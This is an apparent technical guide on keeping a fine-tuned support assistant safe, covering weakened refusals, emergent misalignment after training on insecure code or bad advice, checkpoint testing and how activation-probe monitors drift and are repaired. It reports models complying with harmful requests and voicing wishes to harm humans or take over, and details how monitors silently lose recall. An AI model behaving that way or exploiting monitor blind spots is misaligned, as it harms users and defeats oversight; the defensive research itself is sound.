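For this company, the best reason to use LoRA is that it can switch the added weights on for the engineers and off for the customers. Customers would then keep getting answers from exactly the weights that scored 80%, however much the engineers' version forgets. The old results would still apply to the model customers use, provided that the serving software never sends a customer's question through the engineers' version. If one model has to serve both groups at once, the company doesn't have this option and has to limit how much the model forgets.

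## How safety behaviour changes when training runs long

Fine-tuning can make the support assistant less safe in two ways. The assistant may start to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the training data are harmless. It may also start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code. The company's refusal test consists of harmful requests, so it can detect lost refusals but will probably miss emergent misalignment. In the experiments so far, refusals mostly weakened within a few dozen steps, while misalignment from insecure code often appeared only after the model had learned most of its new task.

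### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with its training to refuse.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning on harmless data changes compliance with harmful requests. They tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain general instructions with answers, and the other two contain mathematics word problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Each run lasted 200 steps with batches of eight, so the model saw 1,600 examples. The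 researchers then gave each version 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful requests. After LoRA training on general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and random seed, and after full fine-tuning on the same data, it complied with 54% to 84%. After training on mathematics or medical questions, it never complied with more than 1.4%. For example, when asked how to rob a bank, the model refused both before fine-tuning and after training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but it began to list the steps after training on the general instructions in Alpaca.

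The engineers' logs have one kind of input and one kind of answer, so they resemble the mathematics problems more than they resemble Alpaca. This is mildly encouraging, but the type of data doesn't reliably predict how safety will change. Training on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Cao and colleagues found unaffected. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically differed by 5 points in compliance, and in one case by 26, so a reassuring trial run doesn't guarantee that the final run will be safe.

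Cao and colleagues also tested 40 of their LoRA runs at intermediate checkpoints. In the 22 runs that ended with weaker refusals, the median rise in compliance was as follows:

| Step | Examples seen | Rise in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 9 points |
| 50 | 400 | 18 points |
| 100 | 800 | 20 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 22 points |

In the other 18 runs, the median rise was zero at every checkpoint. Most of the damage had therefore happened by step 50, so early stopping would help little unless the model learns its new task within a few dozen steps. The levelling-off might mean that a much longer run does little further harm, but these runs were only a twentieth as long as the company's. They also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the damage may come later at a lower rate. The full fine-tuning runs used 2 × 10⁻⁵ and still did severe damage within 200 steps.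 If that damage is a steady change of the kind described earlier, the company could see similar damage within about 400 steps at 10⁻⁵, a tenth of its planned run.

Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed refusals rather than erased them, because the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Forgetting that distinction is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in refusals.

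Public models show a smaller and less consistent effect. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found that eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than that model. Most of the drop came from the base model, which never had instruction tuning and scored 17.5 points lower, and one other model, which scored 14.2 points lower. The remaining six averaged only about 1.3 points lower. A smaller group built on Qwen3 1.7B showed no average drop. These averages don't isolate the effect of harmless fine-tuning, because the sample also includes models that people deliberately made unsafe.

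### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to kill humans or take over the world. Versions trained on secure code did not give such answers. In the best-known result, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, but the researchers had picked those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

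Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models with LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples. They also trained each model on secure code. Any fine-tuning may lower a safety score, so the difference between the two versions is a better measure of the insecure code's effect.

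The main test has 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power. Each model completes every sentence three times, and another language model scores the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One sentence begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust. In the completion by the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure-code version's completion, the speaker confronted the person with a gun.

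GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, but not on every test. Higher scores are better in each row:

| Test | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completions | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 98.1% |

A company that ran only the refusal test would have seen a 0.9-point drop and probably approved the model. Testing for emergent misalignment requires open-ended questions that don't ask for anything harmful.

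Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions with both random seeds. Three more did so with one seed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the support assistant, differed by 0.22 and 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, neither significant. Across the 13 models, misalignment increased with size (a correlation of 0.67), but the two most affected models may account for much of this, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

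### Stopping before misalignment appears

To find out when misalignment began, Schreiber and Goldstein tested the open models at intermediate checkpoints. They describe saving one every five steps, although most of the steps they report are multiples of four. At each checkpoint they also measured how much of the new task the model had learned:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%$$

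*S* measures how secure the model's code is, so it falls as the model learns to write insecure code. If *S* fell from 90 to 30 over the whole run, a checkpoint with a score of 34 would be 56/60, or about 93%, of the way through the drop.

In the first of the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the insecure-code and secure-code versions were about equally well aligned up to step 8. By then the insecure-code version had seen 1,024 examples, less than a fifth of the data, and had made 93.3% of its progress on the task. Its alignment then fell sharply, finishing 3.06 points below that of the secure-code version. In the second run, which used a different seed, the insecure-code version had learned the whole task by step 8, and its alignment finished 4.42 points below that of the secure-code version.

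Seven of the runs on insecure code ended in significant misalignment, and all seven had an earlier checkpoint without it:

| Model | Last safe step | Task progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 32 | 100% |
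| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 87.2% |

Stopping at the last safe step kept 93% of task performance on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it halved when only the seed changed, so nobody could have chosen it in advance from another model's result or even from an earlier run of the same model.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a different one might work better.

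In these results, "safe" means only that a checkpoint's score didn't differ significantly from the secure-code version's. The researchers started at the end of each run and worked backwards until they found such a checkpoint. A checkpoint can pass a noisy test by luck, and a difference that isn't significant can still be large. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B finished 0.99 points below its secure-code version, which narrowly missed significance and so didn't count as misalignment, while Qwen3-235B's difference of 1.02 points did. The secure-code versions had sometimes become less aligned themselves, so a checkpoint that matches one may still be worse than the original model. The scores also depend on the judge, and a second language model agreed with it only moderately.

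Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. The researchers gave early-stopped models system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one, so early stopping had prevented most of the damage there. But under three hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code version's 21% to 27%. It was apparently already misaligned at the "safe" checkpoint, and the ordinary test didn't reveal it.

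### When the task itself is harmful advice

Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became broadly misaligned, including the 8-billion-parameter ones. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, after an average of 39% of the total fall in training loss, and one model had no safe checkpoint. No model could keep 90% of its progress and avoid misalignment. The medical advice is close in subject to the test's sentences about harm and human safety, so the test partly measures what the models were learning.

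The more favourable medical result was for truthfulness. Seven of the 12 models did worse on TruthfulQA by the end of training. Schreiber and Goldstein report that early stopping could avoid this in four of six cases (67%) while keeping at least 90% of the progress. The seventh model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, had no safe checkpoint, and they left it out of the calculation. Including it lowers the figure to four of seven (57%).

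Fine-tuning on insecure code sometimes damaged truthfulness early as well. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 Base run, the last checkpoint with intact truthfulness had learned only 5.9% of the task, and in one Llama 3.1 70B run it had learned none. Of the 15 insecure-code runs that harmed truthfulness or alignment, only five harmed both, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

### Does overtraining cause the misalignment?

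Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to training that continues after the model has nearly learned the task. But extra training can't be the whole cause, because in their own comparison, models trained on secure code for just as many steps didn't develop the same misalignment. The flawed examples are necessary, and the extra steps at most determine how severe the misalignment becomes. "Overtrained" is also a strong word for 43 steps in a single pass over the data, compared with the twenty passes the company plans.

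Longer runs do provide some support for their view. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on incorrect financial advice while trying to block the misalignment inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations down into many separate features, and found 20 features that could make the original model misbehave or make a misaligned one behave better. They then added a penalty to the training loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

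$$\max(0,\; z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{original}})^2$$

where *z* is the strength of the feature in each model. If the feature was at 0.3 in the original model and rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.04 before weighting. If it falls to 0.2, there is no penalty. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse treatment.

After one epoch without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none before training. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and the strongest cut it to 2.8% but also made 12% of answers incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. With a penalty three times as strong as the moderate one, it reached about 32% after two epochs.

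Misalignment probably returned because the model learned to carry the harmful signal through features that the penalty, applied at layer 20 of 32, didn't cover. It returned even when the researchers froze the later layers, so those layers didn't need to learn a way around the penalty. When the researchers replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token, the misalignment disappeared, which showed that the harmful signal was already present at layer 20. A new search found other features at that layer that could control the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

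A safeguard that works for one epoch may therefore fail in a longer run. But the experiment is evidence against explaining misalignment by overtraining alone, because without the penalty, 40% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned after a single epoch. It also shows that the small models' resistance to insecure code doesn't extend to other kinds of flawed data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar early rise in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that learned from misaligned teacher models. With SFT, the misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch and 33.5% after three. With another training method, it kept rising, from 34.8% to 42.2%.

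How much the model has learned from the flawed data may matter more than the number of training steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several flawed datasets and found that broad misalignment generally increased as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice, looking for a training schedule that could break this link. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly. They searched for pairs of runs where one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other.

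None of the schedules was clearly safer than the others at the same loss. The largest advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a test of 24 questions, but it shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points on sets of 200 or more, so most of it was probably noise. The result comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that early stopping works mainly by limiting how much the model learns from bad examples. This could be consistent with the DeepSeek-V3.1 run. A task score can level off while the loss continues to fall, so a model that seems to have finished learning may still be learning from the data.

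Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. That effect may be the general weakening that any fine-tuning can cause, and it is a reason to test for harmful answers even when the training data look sound. The engineers' diagnoses may not be entirely sound. An engineer in a hurry might recommend switching off a certificate check or giving every user full access to a folder, and such advice resembles insecure code. The flawed datasets in these experiments were flawed throughout, so the experiments can't show how many such records would do harm.

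Superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and appeared to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the last phase, so its apparent resistance had come largely from the length difference. The engineers' diagnoses are much shorter than the assistant's normal answers, so the company could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of content.

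Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights abruptly change direction when misalignment sets in. If that were reliable, a developer could detect misalignment without running any safety tests. In the only model they tested, Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases. They accept that emergent misalignment exists and, like Schreiber and Goldstein, found that a standard test of harmful requests barely detected it.

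### When to run the safety tests

Neither the training loss nor the weights reliably show when safety behaviour has changed, so the company has to run safety tests at several checkpoints during training as well as at the end. It should start early, because refusals can weaken within 25 steps. With batches of 256, its run would also reach 1,024 examples by step 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated after that point. It should also keep testing late in the run, because misalignment can return in later epochs. For a run of 4,000 steps, a reasonable plan would be to test at steps 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If a score drops between two of these steps, the company can test checkpoints in between if it saved them. At 16-bit precision, a checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so saving a few dozen is practical.

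The company should run the refusal test, a set of ordinary open-ended questions and a truthfulness test on each of these checkpoints, and compare the scores with the reference model's. The open-ended set should have at least a few hundred questions, given how much the results on 24 questions exaggerated the differences between schedules. The company should also try hostile system prompts on the checkpoint it intends to keep, since Qwen3-235B's problem showed up only under those prompts.

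The company can choose that checkpoint more safely by working forwards from the start of the run and stopping at the first clear failure than by working backwards from the end and accepting the first pass. If safety scores have already fallen at step 5 or 10, stopping training early won't help, and the company will have to change the data or the training settings and start again from the reference model.

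## Re-checking monitors that read internal activations

The safety tests described above cover only the assistant's answers, so they don't measure whether its activation probe still works. The fine-tuned model might refuse every harmful request in the test while the probe misses most of them or flags ordinary customers. The company has to re-test the probe separately, even if the model's answers haven't changed.

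### What ties a probe to one version of the model

To build a probe, developers take requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers for each token. Developers use the numbers for one token or average them over several. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each number so that harmful requests tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores:

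$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for request *x*, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold *T*. Developers usually choose *T* to give a target false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that set off the alarm. The probe's recall is the share of harmful requests that set off the alarm.

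Suppose there were only two activations. In the reference model, harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0), so the probe uses the first number as its score, with a threshold of 3. Fine-tuning might rotate this pattern by 90 degrees, so that harmful requests average (0, 4). The two groups are as far apart as before, but both now score about 0, so the probe can't separate them. Or fine-tuning might add 3 to the first number for every request, which leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes about half of the harmless requests over the threshold.

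The training loss on logs depends only on the model's outputs, so it penalises neither change.

### How often unchanged probes fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and tested the same probes again. One kind of probe detected harmful requests, another detected private information, and a third detected high-stakes situations, using artificial examples. The fourth, which Duan calls a refusal-compliance probe, used XSTest, a set of questions that mixes harmful ones with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

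Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA runs, one each on general instructions, refusals and removing private information, and three more were the same runs with the added weights merged into the original ones. The last was QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on top of a quantized model. Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained it on five different samples of the data, which gave 2,520 usable combinations. A large drop means a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

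| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the serving software applies it.

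Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for privacy probes, 36% for harmfulness probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for refusal-compliance probes. Privacy probes may have done worst partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled private information.

These percentages understate the risk from fine-tuning, because a third of the combinations for each probe involved only quantization. Harmfulness probes had 226 large drops, and quantization caused 16 large drops across all four kinds of probe. Even if all 16 were in harmfulness probes, the other 210 came from fine-tuning, so at least half of the 420 fine-tuned combinations had a large drop. By the same calculation, at least 82% of privacy probes had a large drop after fine-tuning.

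The company's probe detects harmful requests, so the company should expect roughly even odds of a large drop. The risk could be lower, because Duan fixed six layers in advance and the failures clustered at particular layers, whereas a developer would normally pick a layer that works well. It could also be higher, because Duan didn't compare short runs with long ones, and none of the training data resembled machine logs.

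### Why AUC understates the problem

Harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUC, but a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. High-stakes probes lost 0.014 AUC and nearly 12 points of recall.

A simple model shows why the two figures differ so much. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

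$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{recall at 1\% false alarms} = \Phi(d - 2.33)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.95, like the company's, corresponds to *d* = 2.33 and a recall of 50%. So even before fine-tuning, a probe with this AUC would miss half of all harmful requests at that false-alarm rate. If *d* shrinks to 2.0, AUC falls only to 0.92, but recall falls to 37%. Most of the thresholds that count towards AUC would give far too many false alarms to be usable, while recall at 1% depends on the few harmless requests with the highest scores.

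Duan's harmfulness probes had a median starting AUC of 0.946. For a probe that starts there, an AUC drop of 0.024 lowers recall by about 10 points by these formulas, close to what Duan measured. Individual results are noisier than this agreement suggests, because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, and 1% of 150 is one or two prompts.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good recall. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 that detected only 64% and 72% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

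Duan's recall figures also depend on using a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the updated model, but a company may well keep the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this using harmful-request probes on pairs of earlier and later versions of public models. They set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on the earlier model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the later one.

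Nine of the 18 comparisons started from a base model, and most of these compared it with its instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the other nine comparisons, mostly between models that already had instruction tuning, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, and every probe would have met Duan's AUC criteria.

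In the worst case, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. If the company's customers sent 10,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. In the bell-curve model, raising every score by only 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

A fall in a monitor's scores is more dangerous than a rise, because missed detections draw no complaints. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level and recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

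The company can detect most such shifts by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim tried this on every layer they tested in the first group. It caught 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC, and correctly passed 89% of the rest.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves with LoRA. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, and after 100 steps it was 10 times. After the same numbers of steps on Alpaca's general instructions, it was 1.6 and 1.4 times the target. The threshold can therefore become inaccurate very early in fine-tuning and then partly recover, and the type of data may matter more than the number of steps. The company's logs contain no safety examples,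 which is mildly reassuring.

### Probes that survive a rotation

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Duan's. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples written by the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

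The models' activations had changed considerably. What Tsatsos calls the safety direction, the line from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, had rotated by 17° to 35°. Directions built from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

A rotation of this size should do limited harm. The probe measures activations along one fixed line. If the two groups are round clouds of points and the line between their centres turns away from the probe's line by an angle θ, the distance the probe measures shrinks from *d* to *d* cos θ. For a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.95, the formulas above then give:

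| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.95 | 50% |
| 17° | 96% | 0.94 | 46% |
| 35° | 82% | 0.91 | 34% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.79 | 12% |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 1% |

AUC would not fall by 0.05 until the rotation reached about 39°, which is more than any rotation Tsatsos measured. But a stable AUC isn't enough, because in the same table a 35° rotation lowers recall by 16 points.

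On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a probe trained on those models could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, and movement in those directions doesn't change the score. The distilled models also separated the two groups slightly better than the base models did, which made up for some of the loss.

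So both results can be true if the fine-tuning in Duan's experiments moved the activations further along the lines that the probes measured. Duan didn't report the angles, which leaves this unconfirmed. The designs also differed in several ways that could matter:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Probe target | Harmfulness, high stakes, private information, XSTest | XSTest |
| Tokens | Final token of the prompt | Average of the last eight |
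| Prompt format | Chat format | Raw text |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | Chosen for accuracy |
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| Further training | LoRA and QLoRA | Distillation or full instruction tuning |

The probe target explains part of the disagreement. Duan's refusal-compliance probes also used XSTest, and they were by far the most stable, with a median AUC loss of 0.005. But XSTest probes can still lose performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's set-up with Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. After LoRA and QLoRA training on refusals, ordinary XSTest probes kept less of their performance than an alternative design described below.

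The choice of tokens may matter too. The final token of a chat-formatted prompt comes just before the model's answer, so its activations probably depend heavily on what the model is about to write, which is what fine-tuning changes. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and, like Tsatsos, found that AUC hardly moved. Duan's probes lost 0.082 of AUC on the model's responses and 0.030 on its prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because many other things differed, but Duan's results are still the closer guide for a company whose probe reads the final token of a chat prompt.

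After distillation, the thresholds of Tsatsos's probes held up less well than their AUCs. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

Further training can damage probes much more heavily. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on small 8-layer models that were learning to write stories from a template. Within 1,500 further training steps, the probes were close to random guessing in all three runs. The company plans 4,000 steps, but it can't use this result to predict how quickly its own probe will degrade. A tiny model that is still learning its only task may well reorganise its activations far more than a large pretrained one, and DeepSeek's distilled models were trained very extensively without losing the signal that Tsatsos's probes used. The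 slow representational drift described earlier is one more reason to test the probe on the exact checkpoint the company intends to keep.

### Repairing a probe

The cheapest repair for a fallen AUC is realignment, which needs no labels. The company runs the same ordinary prompts through the reference model and the fine-tuned one, records both sets of activations, and fits a map *A* that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible:

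$$\min_A \sum_i \big\lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

The old probe then scores *A h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) instead of *h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*). In the two-activation example, *A* would rotate the pattern back by 90 degrees. Since the probe only takes a weighted sum, the company can multiply the probe's weights by *A* in advance, so the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the original.

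Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair. It succeeded in all 111 by a lenient standard, which required a probe to recover half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. But the typical recovery was almost complete, with harmfulness probes returning to about 0.95 and privacy probes to about 0.86. Dingeto's probes recovered fully with a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations.

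It is less clear which kind of map works best. In Dingeto's small models, a pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching some directions. But rotation worked better in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), which moved probes between six models using 600 unlabelled sentences. More flexible maps matched the activations more closely, but the probes then worked less well because those maps shrank some directions more than others and distorted the one the probe relied on. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the probe works again. The company should try both kinds of map and compare them on labelled prompts, if it has any.

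After realignment, the company should reset the threshold. Duan reports that no repaired probe needed its scores recalibrated, but the test for success used AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. When Shire and Kim realigned their probes and kept the old thresholds, the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a flexible map and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. If fine-tuning hasn't lowered AUC, the company can skip realignment and just reset the threshold.

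Resetting the threshold involves running known harmless requests through the new model, sorting their scores, and setting the threshold so that 1% of them reach it. In all nine of the comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't restore recall, however. In the Mistral case with 15% false alarms, recall had apparently doubled from 40% to 79%, but it was 35% after the reset, so the extra detections had come entirely from the looser threshold.

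Using more harmless requests makes the threshold more precise. With 1,000 requests, a 1% threshold is set by the ten highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The requests should also come from the company's own traffic, because Alpman and Altun found that thresholds set on one kind of harmless prompt gave too many false alarms on another. The company's stored support questions would suit the customers' version, while engineers who paste in logs need a threshold set on harmless logs.

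The next option, which takes more work, is to refit the probe with a few labelled examples from the new model. This may take surprisingly few labels. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a probe moved from another model without labels was only as good as a new one trained on at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, about 20 for two other tasks, and 57 for a task based on mathematics problems. Realignment should work better between two versions of one model, which are more alike, but labelling a few dozen examples is still little work.

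Full retraining works best, but it costs the most if people have to label new data. In Duan's experiments, retraining probes on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Alpman and Altun advise retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available, and the company in the example has no reason to have deleted its own. It only has to run the old prompts through the new model and fit the probe again, which takes far less computing than the fine-tuning did. It should hold out some labelled prompts to measure the new probe's AUC and recall.

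The company can reuse old labels only if they describe the request. A request for help building a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it. But if a probe predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will give a wrong answer, fine-tuning can change the correct labels. Alpman and Altun tested a probe for whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. It scored 0.82 when they trained it on the model being tested and 0.62 when they transferred it from another model, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts. For such probes, the company has to collect and label the new model's answers.

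A different design might need fewer repairs. Bakker and Louizos describe each request by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. After an update, the company runs the anchors through the new model again. If fine-tuning has rotated all the activations together, the angles stay the same and so do the scores. This design held up better after the training on refusals, but Alpman and Altun found that a plain rotation worked clearly better for moving probes between different models.

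If the company uses LoRA and switches the adapter off for customers, the customers' version keeps its old probe and threshold, and only the engineers' version needs this work.

### When the information is gone

All these repairs assume that the new model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If fine-tuning has made the two groups' activations the same, no map or amount of relabelling can separate them again.

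Fine-tuning usually moves information within a model without destroying it. Duan's retrained probes are direct evidence of this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning, though their distribution changes. Cao and colleagues' chat models also kept a clear internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests after their refusals had weakened.

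But fine-tuning can also remove information from a model's activations. Dingeto trained a small pretrained model, Pythia 160M, to keep certain words readable from its activations. A newly trained probe could then identify which of 64 words had appeared eight tokens earlier with 99% accuracy. Dingeto then stopped this extra training and fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text, fitting a new probe at each stage. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model that never had the extra training. Accuracy also fell when the fine-tuning text resembled the original pretraining data, so the shift in data wasn't the cause. Words outside the extra training stayed about as readable as before, which suggests that the information most at risk is what the model doesn't need for its current task.

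The company has to train a new probe on the new model to find out whether information has moved or disappeared. The information may still be there even if the old probe fails or an attempt to realign it fails. When Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for mathematical correctness to the open model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe scored 0.52, barely better than chance, but a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.78.

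If the new probe fails too, the company should try other layers and a small nonlinear classifier, because a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. If those also fail, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint where a probe still works, or replace the probe with a separate classifier that reads the text of the request. A text classifier usually takes more compute to run, but fine-tuning the assistant can't make it less accurate because it doesn't use the assistant's activations.

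## Checking that the old tests still measure the same thing

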